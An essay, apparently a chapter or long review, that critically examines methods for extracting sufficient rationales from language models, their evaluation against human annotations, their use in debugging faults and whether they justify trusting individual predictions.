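The last column of this table, derived from the two before it, gives the possible range for the share of rationales that both contained the key word and avoided the distractor.

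| Method | Contains the key word | Avoids the distractor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 100% | 66.7% | 67% |
| ReAGent | 93.0% | 71.0% | 64–71% |
| Attention, last layer | 89.8% | 74.5% | 64–75% |
| Attention, all layers | 93.6% | 70.7% | 64–71% |
| Gradient SHAP | 100% | 59.2% | 59% |
| Integrated gradients | 98.7% | 50.3% | 49–50% |
| Attention rollout | 35.7% | 93.0% | 29–36% |
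| Gradient times embedding | 47.1% | 47.1% | 0–47% |

Attention rollout avoided the distractor most often, but this means little because it also missed the key word in almost two thirds of cases. A method that always selected the last few tokens of the prompt would avoid the distractor every time without ever selecting "Japan".

Attention averaged over all layers avoided the distractor 2% of the time in the original experiment and 71% of the time here. The models differ, but most of the change probably comes from the shorter rationales. When the rationales are the same length, greedy rationalization no longer has a clear lead over ReAGent or simple attention in picking relevant tokens. Its remaining advantage is that its rationales are guaranteed to be sufficient.

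Zhao and Shan acknowledge that the set-up favours greedy search, since the rationales have exactly the length that greedy search needs. If the greedy rationale has seven tokens, a method that ranks "Japan" ninth fails, although two more tokens might have given it a sufficient subset. However, equal lengths help the other methods avoid the distractor, because they would otherwise have to keep adding tokens.

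### Comparing rationales with people's choices

To test plausibility, Vafa and colleagues needed to know which words people would choose. They used Lambada, a collection of story passages in which people can reliably guess the last word only after reading the whole passage. They chose passages whose last word does not appear earlier, because a repeated word would be too easy to guess.

Each passage required two volunteers:

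1. The selector read the whole passage and ranked 15 words by how much they would help someone guess the last one. The word just before the gap always had to come first.
2. The predictor saw these words one at a time, with spaces showing how much text was missing, and made a guess after each.

The human rationale consists of the words visible when the predictor first guessed the last word or a synonym. This is close to the definition of a model's rationale, but with a person making the prediction. Vafa and colleagues collected 107 of these rationales, averaging 6.0 words in length. A second pair of volunteers repeated 15% of the passages, and the agreement between the pairs was 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

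They measured the overlap between a model's rationale $A$ and the human rationale $B$ in two ways:

$$\text{IOU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

Greedy rationales averaged 17.9 tokens, with an IOU of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.35. The next-best method was attention averaged over all layers, with 48.7 tokens, an IOU of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.28.

These scores again partly reflect rationale length. If an 18-token rationale contained all six tokens that a person chose, its F1 would still be only 0.50. When Vafa and colleagues compared just the first five tokens from each method, averaged attention matched people better than greedy rationalization on both measures, but it then needed many more tokens before GPT-2 made the prediction.

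Some of the overlap is also guaranteed, because human and greedy rationales must both include the last word of the context. If a human rationale has six one-token words, a rationale consisting of only that last word would have an F1 of 2/7, or 0.29. Greedy rationalization scored only slightly higher.

GPT-2 needed about three times as much text as people did, though words and tokens are not quite the same unit. One reason may be that people are better at guessing what is missing. They also had an easier task because a synonym counted as correct.

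For translation, Vafa and colleagues used a public dataset of 500 alignments, in which people had linked words in English translations to the corresponding German words. Greedy rationales contained an average of 4.9 German tokens, compared with at least 10.2 for the other methods. Their alignment error rate, where lower is better, was 0.78, against 0.82 for the best alternatives. But the first German token selected was in the human alignment slightly more often with averaged attention (66%) than with greedy rationalization (64%).

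Vafa and colleagues also report an IOU of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.24 for the greedy rationales in this test. For any two sets, F1 is at least as high as IOU, so they must have averaged the two measures differently or made a mistake.

A word alignment is a questionable standard for judging a rationale. Suppose a model is translating "Er wohnt in New York" and has produced "He lives in New". It may predict "York" from the English words alone. The correct rationale would then omit the German "York", but scoring it against the alignment would count that omission as an error.

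### When people's choices are not enough for the model

Carter and colleagues tested human annotations on the model itself. For some of their beer reviews, a person had marked the sentences about aroma. They ran their network on the marked sentences alone and calculated

$$f(x_S) - f(x),$$

where $S$ contains the marked sentences and $f$ is the predicted aroma rating. This is the ERASER sufficiency score with the sign reversed. It varied widely between reviews, and the marked sentences often did not preserve the network's decision. The network was basing many of its ratings on words outside the sentences that people considered relevant.

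When the sentences that people marked in a review do not preserve the network's rating, a faithful rationale has to differ from the human one. A method that reproduced the marked sentences would get the highest score for plausibility but would be wrong about the network. The subsets that Carter and colleagues found were more likely to lie inside the marked sentences when those sentences did preserve the rating, with a correlation of 0.49 between the two measures.

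Before using an annotation to judge rationales, researchers can run the model on the annotated words alone and discard the annotation if the prediction changes. Vafa and colleagues do not report whether GPT-2 could guess the last word of each Lambada passage from the words that were enough for a person. If it usually couldn't, the low overlap is better evidence about GPT-2 than about the methods for finding rationales. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) also uses sufficiency to measure how informative human rationales are to a model.

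Even an annotation that passes this check may be only one of many sufficient subsets. A shorter rationale elsewhere in the text could be equally correct without overlapping it.

Carter and colleagues also compared the subsets selected for their DNA networks with protein-binding patterns that biologists had established, a test that doesn't depend on readers' opinions. Their subsets were significantly closer to these patterns than the other methods' subsets were. They argue that such accurate networks must have learned the real biological mechanism. That is plausible for DNA, but they later reported overinterpretation in image classifiers, which suggests that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the real mechanism.

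### Scores that reward keeping more text

Zhao and Shan's main evaluation of ReAGent used softer versions of the ERASER scores. These versions randomly set parts of the input to zero instead of deleting tokens, and a token's importance score determines how likely it is to be kept. A token with a score of 0.8 is kept with probability 0.8 when measuring soft sufficiency and 0.2 when measuring soft comprehensiveness. The softer versions are meant to test all the scores at once and avoid the unnatural inputs that deletion creates.

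The effect on the model is the Hellinger distance between its next-token probabilities before and after the change:

$$d = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{v}\left(\sqrt{p(v)} - \sqrt{p'(v)}\right)^2}.$$

If $d_0$ is the distance when the whole input is zero, soft sufficiency is $\max(0,\, 1 - d/d_0)$ and soft comprehensiveness is $d/d_0$. Higher scores are better on both measures. Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on three tasks and six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. When they averaged the results by task and by model, ReAGent came first in 17 of 18 comparisons.

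Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in these sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests. In the sufficiency test, the expected share of text kept equals the average importance score, so a method that gives every token a high score keeps more text and gets a better result. The same method removes more text in the comprehensiveness test, which improves that result too.

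They demonstrated this on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while gradient methods such as integrated gradients kept around 20. The random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, and no established method they tested exceeded 0.089.

Their correction makes every method keep the same amount. They raise each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$ and choose $\alpha$ so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

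$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. Suppose a method gives two tokens scores of 0.81 and 0.09, and the target is 0.6. With $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the scores become 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The order of the tokens stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

They applied the corrected measures to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets, and included their own new method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. DeepLIFT, another method in the comparison, is similar to integrated gradients. The averages for some of the methods were:

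| Method | Sufficiency, Llama | Sufficiency, Mistral | Comprehensiveness, Llama | Comprehensiveness, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |

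After the correction, every real method has better average sufficiency than random scores. ReAGent is the weakest on both models, although Huang and Chan ran it with far fewer steps than Zhao and Shan did, to save time. Several methods are no better than random on comprehensiveness.

Grad-ELLM has the best comprehensiveness on both models, but there are two reasons for caution. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan chose how many of the network's layers it uses based on the same measures they then report. Also, its lead on Llama comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ, where the values are several times larger than elsewhere. Without BoolQ, it averages 0.55, slightly below plain attention at 0.57. On the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, Grad-ELLM again had the best comprehensiveness, at 0.420, but attention was almost level at 0.416 and had the best sufficiency.

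The methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the text was kept. This is the most important result for rationales, which usually keep much less. Huang and Chan suggest that the tasks may require a lot of context, or that the methods may rank the top tokens incorrectly. The test itself could also be responsible. Llama and Mistral were not trained on inputs with most of the tokens set to zero, so the test lacks what Madsen and colleagues call validity, and the predictions may be arbitrary when little text is kept.

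The correction of raising scores to a positive power can't be applied to a rationale, because its scores are all 0 or 1 and wouldn't change. One can instead compare the rationale with other subsets of the same length. For a seven-token rationale for "Tokyo", one could draw several hundred random seven-token subsets, all including the last token of the context, and run the model on each. If almost none of them produce "Tokyo", the prediction depends on which words the model receives, and the rationale is a set that produces it. If many of them do, the rationale is still sufficient, but its particular words explain very little.

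## Using rationales to find faults in a model

A rationale can help a developer trace a fault in four steps:

1. Choose a prediction that looks wrong, or one that is right although the context seems to give no good reason for it.
2. Find its rationale.
3. Look in the rationale for a word that should have no bearing on the answer.
4. Change that word in the full context, leave the rest alone, and run the model again.

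The first three steps produce only a suspicion. The evidence for a fault comes from the fourth, which the rationale can't supply.

### From an odd word to a confirmed fault

Suppose a gas supplier uses a language model to complete reports of phone calls. One report reads "Logged by the night desk. Caller smells gas in the kitchen. Urgency:" and the model continues with "low", which is dangerously wrong. The rationale contains "night", "Urgency" and the colon, which is included by default. "Night" should make no difference, since a gas leak is as urgent at night as during the day. Perhaps the model learned to associate "night" with low urgency because most night callers in the training data had questions about their bills.

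If so, "low" is a perfectly good guess for a model that receives only "night", "Urgency" and the colon. The fault is that the model still predicts "low" when it also receives "smells gas", and the rationale doesn't show which word causes this. The developer therefore edits the full report, with these invented results:

| Change to the report | Prediction |
|---|---|
| None | "low" |
| "night" becomes "day" | "high" |
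| "kitchen" becomes "hallway" | "low" |

Changing "night" corrects the prediction and changing an unrelated word doesn't, so the model relied on "night" in this report. Because the edited reports are still ordinary text, the result can't be due to a gap left by deleting a word.

If changing "night" to "day" had left the prediction at "low", "night" might still be part of the problem. The word "kitchen" might also be enough for the model to predict "low", perhaps because many callers asked about their cookers. A search that returns only one rationale would miss this second one. The developer could mask "night" and search again, as Carter and colleagues do to collect separate subsets. If that search found "kitchen", the developer could then change both words together.

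Testing a correct prediction requires a different edit. Suppose the night caller only asks how to read a meter, and the model predicts "low" with the same rationale. Changing "night" to "day" will probably leave the prediction at "low", because the meter question alone is enough for that prediction. Keeping "night" and replacing the question with a report of a gas leak is more informative.

A fault confirmed in one report may still be limited to that report. A developer who reads a hundred rationales will probably find a strange word in some of them, however good the model is. To test for a general fault, the developer could take 200 urgent reports from the day desk that the model gets right, change "day" to "night", and count how many predictions fall to "low". If 150 do, the model has learned a bad rule, but if only three do, the cause is more likely peculiar to those reports.

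*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this kind of test for text classifiers. One of its datasets is MNLI, a standard collection for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The odds that the correct answer is "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. But a pattern in the data doesn't prove that a model trained on that data uses it.

Their program first checks whether the classifier predicts "contradiction" unusually often when the cue is present but the correct answer is something else. If so, a language model rewrites examples to remove the cue while keeping the meaning, and a second language model checks that the meaning is unchanged. The cue counts as a real shortcut only if the rewriting significantly lowers the probability of the associated answer. On MNLI, the test confirmed nine of ten suspected shortcuts for BERT but only six for RoBERTa.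 A similar test on sentiment classification confirmed none.

In *UNMASK*, a language model reads the training texts and proposes suspect patterns, but rationales could supply them too. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach and examines whether importance scores can guide which words to change.

### Thousands of rationales from a code model

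Another way to learn about a model's general behaviour is to combine the rationales for many single predictions. In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026) did this for models that write code. They presented their method, CodeQ, in April at ICSE, a software engineering conference.

Their main model was codeparrot-small, which has 110 million parameters and writes Python. They fine-tuned it with word dropout at a rate of 0.5, then ran greedy rationalization on its output. If this means they dropped each token with probability one half, fine-tuning rarely included the very short contexts that greedy search uses.

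They used four sets of 100 prompts. The first set contained the first line of a function and part of its body, and the second added a written description of what the function does. The third contained the description and the first line, and the fourth only the description. They collected 30 samples for each prompt, or 12,000 in all. They then used a parser to map each token to a programming category, such as "conditional" for "if", and sorted words in ordinary English into categories such as nouns and verbs.

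Khati and colleagues conclude that the model relies on indentation and punctuation far more than on the logic of the program. For the first set of prompts, they report the average number of times each category appeared in rationales per round of sampling. They also report a median probability for each category, which they interpret as the typical strength of its influence:

| Category | Appearances in rationales | Median probability |
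|---|---|---|
| Structural | 69,100 | 0.064 |
| Punctuation | 36,600 | 0.058 |
| Operators | 5,340 | 0.066 |
| Conditionals | 328 | 0.070 |
| Loops | 261 | 0.092 |

Punctuation appears in the rationales more than 100 times as often as either conditionals or loops, but these raw counts aren't corrected for how common each category is in the prompts. If a prompt has 80 punctuation tokens and two loop keywords, tokens picked at random would include punctuation 40 times as often as loop keywords. Without a comparison to random subsets of the same contexts and the same length, the counts don't show a preference for punctuation. Loops score higher than punctuation on the measure of strength.

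The categories may also hide some of the logic. In a line such as "if balance < 0", only "if" is clearly a conditional, while "balance" and "<" probably count as an identifier and an operator. The table's most frequent category is "errors", which appears 180,000 times and presumably covers code that the parser couldn't analyse, and there is no row for indentation.

Some of the punctuation could come from the search itself. Khati and colleagues say their search starts from an empty set, but they also say they left the greedy algorithm unchanged, and the original always includes the last token. In code, that token is often a bracket or a line break. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) raises the similar question of whether words like "the" get high importance scores because the model relies on them or because the method favours them.

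The conclusion may still be right. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, had already reported overinterpretation in models for code. The models could still find the right code after the researchers masked 80% of the query. The counts from CodeQ add little to that evidence.

Khati and colleagues' second argument uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is. They report an entropy of 18.2 to 20.9 bits for individual tokens and 9.7 to 10.0 bits for categories. They take this drop of about half as proof that the categories capture "genuine, structured reasoning patterns".

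However, grouping can never raise entropy. If $q_c$ is the share of tokens in category $c$, then

$$H(\text{tokens}) = H(\text{categories}) + \sum_c q_c\, H(\text{tokens within } c),$$

and no term in the sum can be negative. Sorting the tokens by their first letter would lower the entropy too. A useful comparison would be with random groups of the same sizes.

The reported entropy of 9.9 is also too high for the 30 categories in the table of counts. A distribution over 30 categories has an entropy of at most $\log_2 30$, or about 4.9 bits, and a value of 9.9 requires more than 900 outcomes. Khati and colleagues must have calculated the entropy over something other than these categories, or made a mistake.

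### What programmers would have marked

Khati and colleagues also surveyed 37 researchers and students with experience in programming and machine learning. The participants looked at five Python completions and five Java tests, and marked the tokens they thought were responsible for a selected part of each output. The Java tests came from a different model, BART-large, which has about 400 million parameters.

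The overlap between these choices and the model's rationales, again measured as IOU, was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation. For comparison, two sets of seven tokens that share one token have an IOU of 0.077.

Khati and colleagues interpret the low overlap as a gap between the model's reasoning and a programmer's. That may be true, but eight of the ten outputs contained errors. It is unclear what a person should mark as the reason for a mistake they would not have made, and a faithful rationale for a mistake should look strange. The difference between 0.074 and 0.306 is also hard to interpret, because the model, the programming language and the task all differed between the two results.

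In the study of CodeQ, 89% of participants agreed that it would help with fine-tuning a model, while 56% agreed that it would help with debugging one and 22% disagreed. These are opinions about examples, since no participant had to find a fault. Khati and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they did not compare CodeQ with any other kind of explanation.

### A rationale made of jobs

The tokens in a sequence model need not be words. In *CAREER*, Vafa, Palikot and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict people's next jobs. Each token is a person's occupation in one year, from a list of 330. They first trained the model, which has 5.6 million parameters, on the résumés of almost 24 million Americans, then fine-tuned it on smaller surveys that represent the population better.

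In one example from a survey, CAREER ranked a person's actual next job, biological technician, first among all possible jobs. Two simpler models that economists might use ranked it 40th and 37th. CAREER's success could have been a fluke, or it could have had a basis in the person's history. A version of greedy rationalization found that three earlier entries were enough for CAREER to make this prediction: animal caretaker, engineering technician and student.

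The rationale makes the prediction look sensible, because someone who has worked with animals and as a technician, and then gone back to study, is a good candidate for a technical job in biology. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the model combines hidden attributes of the three jobs. This is plausible, but the rationale shows only that the three jobs are enough for the prediction, not how the model combines them. The model could instead have learned that many people with these jobs became biological technicians, without representing anything the jobs have in common.

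The choice of candidates also limits which faults a rationale can reveal. In the surveys, CAREER receives each person's gender, ethnicity, education and region as well as their jobs. An employer worried about bias would want to know whether the prediction depends on gender, but the rationale in the example lists only jobs. Changing the recorded gender and running the model again would test this directly.

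### Two accurate models with different evidence

Accuracy alone can't show which of two models will fail in new situations. Carter and colleagues compared models by clustering their sufficient subsets. They collected the subsets from many inputs that had received the same decision, measured the distance between every pair, and grouped nearby ones with the DBSCAN algorithm. For reviews, the distance depended on how many words two subsets shared.

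They trained two networks to predict how highly a beer review rated the aroma. One was an LSTM, which reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory, and the other was a convolutional network, which looks for short local patterns. The two performed about equally well. Some of the clusters from reviews with high predicted ratings were:

| Typical subset | Share of the cluster from the LSTM |
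|---|---|
| "delicious" | 0% |
| "very nice" | 0% |
| "rich chocolate" | 20% |
| "oak chocolate" | 33% |
| "complex aroma" | 70% |

The convolutional network often needed only general praise, whereas the LSTM more often relied on words about smell. Carter and colleagues infer that the convolutional network is worse at distinguishing praise for the aroma from praise for other qualities, such as taste. If they are right, the convolutional network should overrate the aroma in reviews such as "Delicious, but it smells of wet cardboard," which a developer can test.

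They found a similar difference between two networks that recognise handwritten digits. For the digit 4, a convolutional network relied on a few connected strokes, while a simpler network used pixels spread over the whole figure. They expect the convolutional network to be more likely to mistake other characters with similar strokes for a 4.

Carter and colleagues also gave each model the subsets found for the other, and these were usually not enough to produce the same decision. They interpret this as further evidence that the models rely on different things, but it is weaker evidence than the clusters. The cause may be how each network handles missing input, as it may be for their image fragments, which failed to transfer even between networks of the same design.

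### Tests with planted shortcuts

In practice, nobody knows in advance what a model's faults are, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation has found them all. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with image classifiers (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a cue to every training image of one class. The cue was a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

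They checked whether a model had learned the shortcut by adding the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if it then assigned more than 85% of those images to the class with the cue, and as normal if it did so for fewer than 10% for every class and every cue. This is the same kind of test as changing "day" to "night" in 200 gas reports.

The researchers then tried three kinds of explanation: maps that score every pixel, a method that measures the influence of concepts chosen by the user, and a ranking of the training images that most affected a prediction. When the researchers knew which cue to look for and it was visible, the pixel maps and the concept method could detect it, though they worked less well for the blurred background. When the cue was unknown and only images without it were available, none of the methods could reliably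 distinguish a faulty model from a normal one.

The pixel maps also sometimes highlighted the tag in models that didn't rely on it. Sufficient subsets should be less prone to this error because, as Carter and colleagues point out, backward selection always masks features that the model doesn't use.

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and asked how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier for use. They told only some of the participants about the possible shortcuts. No explanation helped the uninformed participants detect the faulty models. Only the concept method helped those who had been told, and only when the cues were visible.

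*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may be effective even when the cue is unknown, and proposed a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. For text, Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in a similar way and found that how well a scoring method worked depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset.

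None of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested returns a sufficient subset, but one of their findings applies directly to rationales. To find an unknown cue, the developer needs examples that contain it and has to recognise it as improper. A rationale can contain only tokens from the context, so "night" will never appear in one if the developer looks only at reports from the day desk.

In the newest controlled test, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) planted signals in the inputs of GPT-2 Small but not in its training data. They therefore tested whether explanations reflect a known change to the input rather than a learned shortcut. They scored features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activations into a large set of more interpretable features.

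The test used pairs of sentences that differed only in a word or so that carried sentiment. The scores identified the change well above chance when it added a sentiment signal (AUROC 0.792), but barely above chance when it removed one (AUROC 0.520).

A developer can easily notice a word in a rationale that should not have influenced the prediction. Many faults, however, consist of ignoring a word that matters, such as "not" in "The patient is not allergic to penicillin", and these are harder to notice. The rationale will lack the ignored word, but rationales also omit words that the model does use. To find out whether the model ignored the word, the developer has to change it in the full context and check whether the prediction changes.

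### Sufficient sets inside the model

Even after a developer has confirmed that "night" leads to "low", the rationale doesn't show how. The model might link the two words directly, or it might first infer that the call is about a bill. To tell which, the developer has to look at the network itself.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) applies the idea of a sufficient subset to a model's internal components. A component is either one unit in a feed-forward layer or one channel of an attention head, which is one of the numbers the head passes on. A set of components is sufficient if the model predicts the same token at a given position when all other components at that position output zero. The rest of the text stays in place, and the model processes the other positions normally.

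The search resembles greedy search followed by pruning. It usually starts with the components whose removal changes the prediction. If these are not enough to recover the original token, it finds the one whose output has fallen most and restores the components that feed into it. Once the model predicts the original token again, the search removes every component not needed for that prediction.

Oskin's main model has the architecture of GPT-2 Small, with 46,080 components, and the median sufficient set contained eight. Sets of eight random components never reproduced the prediction. The eight components that contributed most to the predicted token did so in only 7% of cases. Oskin repeated the search on twelve models from other developers, including these:

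| Model | Predictions tried | Sufficient sets found | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's main model | 150 | 115 | 8 |
| GPT-2, 124M | 150 | 131 | 6 |
| OPT, 125M | 150 | 141 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 150 | 60 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 150 | 102 | 4 |
| Mistral, 7B | 60 | 47 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 60 | 32 | 2 |

Across the twelve models, the median size ranged from 2 to 16 components. The figures cover only confident predictions for which the search succeeded. They also exclude predictions that the model made with no components at that position, which were 12% of the total for the main model. For Qwen2.5 7B, the median of 2 covers only about half of the predictions, and those may be the easy ones. Oskin treats every size as an upper limit, because the search can miss smaller sets.

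The problems that affect rationales also affect sufficient sets of components inside the network. A prediction can have several such sets. When Oskin started the search from random components instead, a fifth of the resulting sets shared no components with the originals. The values that replace the missing components could also matter. Zeros put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so Oskin also tried a fixed linear estimate of what each layer usually adds. The choice made little difference in a comparison with a simpler search, where the median set had 18 components with this estimate and 16 with zeros.

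A small set still depends on the rest of the model, because its attention channels read information that thousands of other components computed at earlier positions. For the gas report, Oskin's method might find eight components that are enough to produce "low" at the final colon, but "night" would already have passed through the whole network by then. The rationale and the internal set therefore provide different information, and a developer could use both.

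Oskin's work also offers an internal version of the fourth debugging step. The weights of a component indicate which tokens it should make more likely. When Oskin amplified single components of the main model, the predicted tokens rose more than those associated with other components in 97% of trials. The weights are a less reliable guide to what activates a unit. For a unit's eight strongest inputs, the tokens predicted from the weights were right about 59% of the time. A developer could be fairly sure that a unit promotes "low", but would still have to change "night" in the report to see whether that word activates it.

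## Whether a rationale is a reason to trust a prediction

Most people who receive a prediction can't edit the input and run the model again, as a developer can. They only need to decide whether to act on the prediction, and the model's average accuracy can be a very poor guide to a single case. Suppose the gas supplier's model assigns the correct urgency to 950 of 1,000 reports, and all 50 errors are among the 100 reports from the night desk. The model's average accuracy is 95%, but its predictions for the night desk are correct only half the time. The night reports may also contain groups with different accuracies, and nobody can keep dividing them until only the report in question is left.

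The EU's AI Act gives people the right to demand an explanation of an individual decision from an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to make it. According to the current text of *Article 86* on the AI Act Service Desk, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules for classifying the relevant systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027.

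### The argument from rationale to trust

A rationale concerns one prediction, so it might supply what the average lacks. The argument would run as follows:

1. These words are enough for the model to make the prediction.
2. The reader can tell whether they are proper grounds for it.
3. A prediction on proper grounds is likely to be right.
4. So if the words are proper grounds, the reader may rely on the prediction.

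Anyone who can run the model can check that a rationale's words are enough to produce the prediction. But the argument for trusting the prediction also assumes that it depends on those words, which may be false because a prediction can have several rationales. Suppose a bank's model predicts that an applicant will default on a loan, and either the words "missed three payments" or the applicant's postcode is enough for this prediction. If the search happens to return the missed payments, the reader sees a respectable reason and doesn't learn that the postcode was also enough.

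Suppose a rationale cites an applicant's missed payments, but the model predicted default from the postcode. The missed payments are still evidence that this applicant will default, so the reader has some reason to trust this prediction. But a reader who goes on to trust the model's other predictions would be relying on the postcode, and the next applicant may have the same postcode and a perfect payment record.

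In the first case, the reader hardly trusts the model at all. The rationale points out one line in a long file, and the reader judges that line using their own knowledge of credit. This is useful because checking one line takes much less time than reading the file, but it only works for readers who know what the line means. A patient who is given two blood values as the rationale for a diagnosis, and doesn't know what they mean, is no better able to judge the diagnosis.

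### When proper grounds lead to a wrong prediction

*Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a film review that a classifier correctly labelled as positive. When the classifier could keep only 20% of the text, its rationale relied on "life-affirming". That word looks like a good reason to call a review positive, but in this review it comes after "not".

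The label was right because the review was positive for other reasons. A classifier that ignores "not" would also label a review positive if it said only "Not life-affirming, and far too long," and the rationale could again be "life-affirming." A reader who sees only that word can't tell which of the two reviews it came from.

The reader can at best estimate the first of these probabilities, but needs the second:

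$$P(\text{prediction is right} \mid x_S) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{prediction is right} \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the whole context and $x_S$ is the rationale. Suppose 90% of reviews that contain "life-affirming" are positive, but only 20% of those that contain "not life-affirming". The reader would then give the prediction a 90% chance on the basis of the rationale and a 20% chance after reading one more word. Such omissions are likely, since rationales rarely include words that count against the prediction.

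Further tests on the model may not reveal the problem. If the classifier ignores "not", putting the word back leaves the prediction unchanged and the rationale passes the test, so somebody has to read the text. The simplest precaution is to highlight the rationale within the full context, or to show the whole sentence around each selected word if the context is too long to read. Shen and colleagues also designed their own method to choose words jointly and favour connected phrases, which makes it more likely to include "not" with the word it negates.

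Grounds can also be relevant but weak. Fever and a cough are proper grounds for suspecting pneumonia, but most people with both have something milder. To decide how far to rely on the prediction, a doctor would need to know how often the model is right when its rationale is "fever" and "cough". A hospital could estimate this from its records by checking how many past predictions with similar rationales were correct. If the model was right in 40 of 100 such cases, the doctor shouldn't rely on the prediction, however sensible the rationale looks. Like overall accuracy, this rate is an average, but it covers cases much closer to the one at hand.

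### Whether readers can judge the words

The remaining premise is that readers can tell proper grounds from improper ones. To do so, they must at least recognise which prediction a rationale's words support. Shen and colleagues tested this with the classifier LimitedInk, which has a selector and a predictor and can produce rationales of any chosen length.

They took 100 film reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly and extracted five rationales from each, containing 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the text. For comparison, they selected random words of the same total lengths. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 110 workers saw only the selected words, with dots in place of the rest, and guessed whether the full review was positive or negative. Each worker saw a given review only once, so nobody could piece it together from several rationales.

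At 10% of the text, people guessed correctly 61% of the time from the classifier's words and 63% of the time from random words. With longer rationales, the classifier's words were better. The F1 scores for the two kinds of review were:

| Share of text shown | Negative, classifier's words | Negative, random words | Positive, classifier's words | Positive, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
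| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that the gain from longer rationales starts to level off at around 40% of the text, whereas most earlier studies on these reviews extracted 10% to 30%. The gain levels off more clearly for negative reviews than for positive ones.

The safer conclusion from the result at 10% is that the shortest rationales were no more helpful than random words, not that random words were better. The totals in the paper imply about 585 guesses for each length and type of selection, so a gap of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The significant difference that Shen and colleagues report is in which labels people guessed, not in how often they were right.

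The experiment also tests a sentiment classifier on a single dataset, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, so its results may not carry over to a language model's next-token predictions. It used only reviews the classifier had labelled correctly, so it didn't test whether readers would notice a wrong prediction.

Those who favour short rationales can reasonably reply that a rationale is supposed to show what the model needs, which may differ from what a person needs. If people can't guess the label from words that are enough for the classifier, that is a true and rather worrying fact about the classifier. Extending the rationale to 40% of the review would make it easier to read by adding words that the classifier can do without. It could also hide a fault. In the gas report, "night" stands out in a rationale of three tokens, but it would be easy to miss among 40% of a long report.

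People can also understand some short selections. In the Lambada experiment by Vafa and colleagues, people guessed the missing word from an average of six words, although other people had chosen those words.

I find this reply convincing for a developer looking for faults. It doesn't help someone who wants to rely on the prediction, because they can't judge whether the words are proper grounds for it if they can't tell what the words support.

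### What explanations do to people's decisions

Even if a rationale gives a careful reader some reason to trust a prediction, people may respond to it differently. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin ran an early experiment on this in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier before seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, and three did afterward.

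The explanations worked as intended, but under favourable conditions. The fault was visible, the students had the right training, and they needed only common knowledge to see that snow is not part of a wolf. When Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in a dog classifier, explanations did not help participants who hadn't been told what to look for.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues found a less encouraging result in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from law school admission tests, with advice from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

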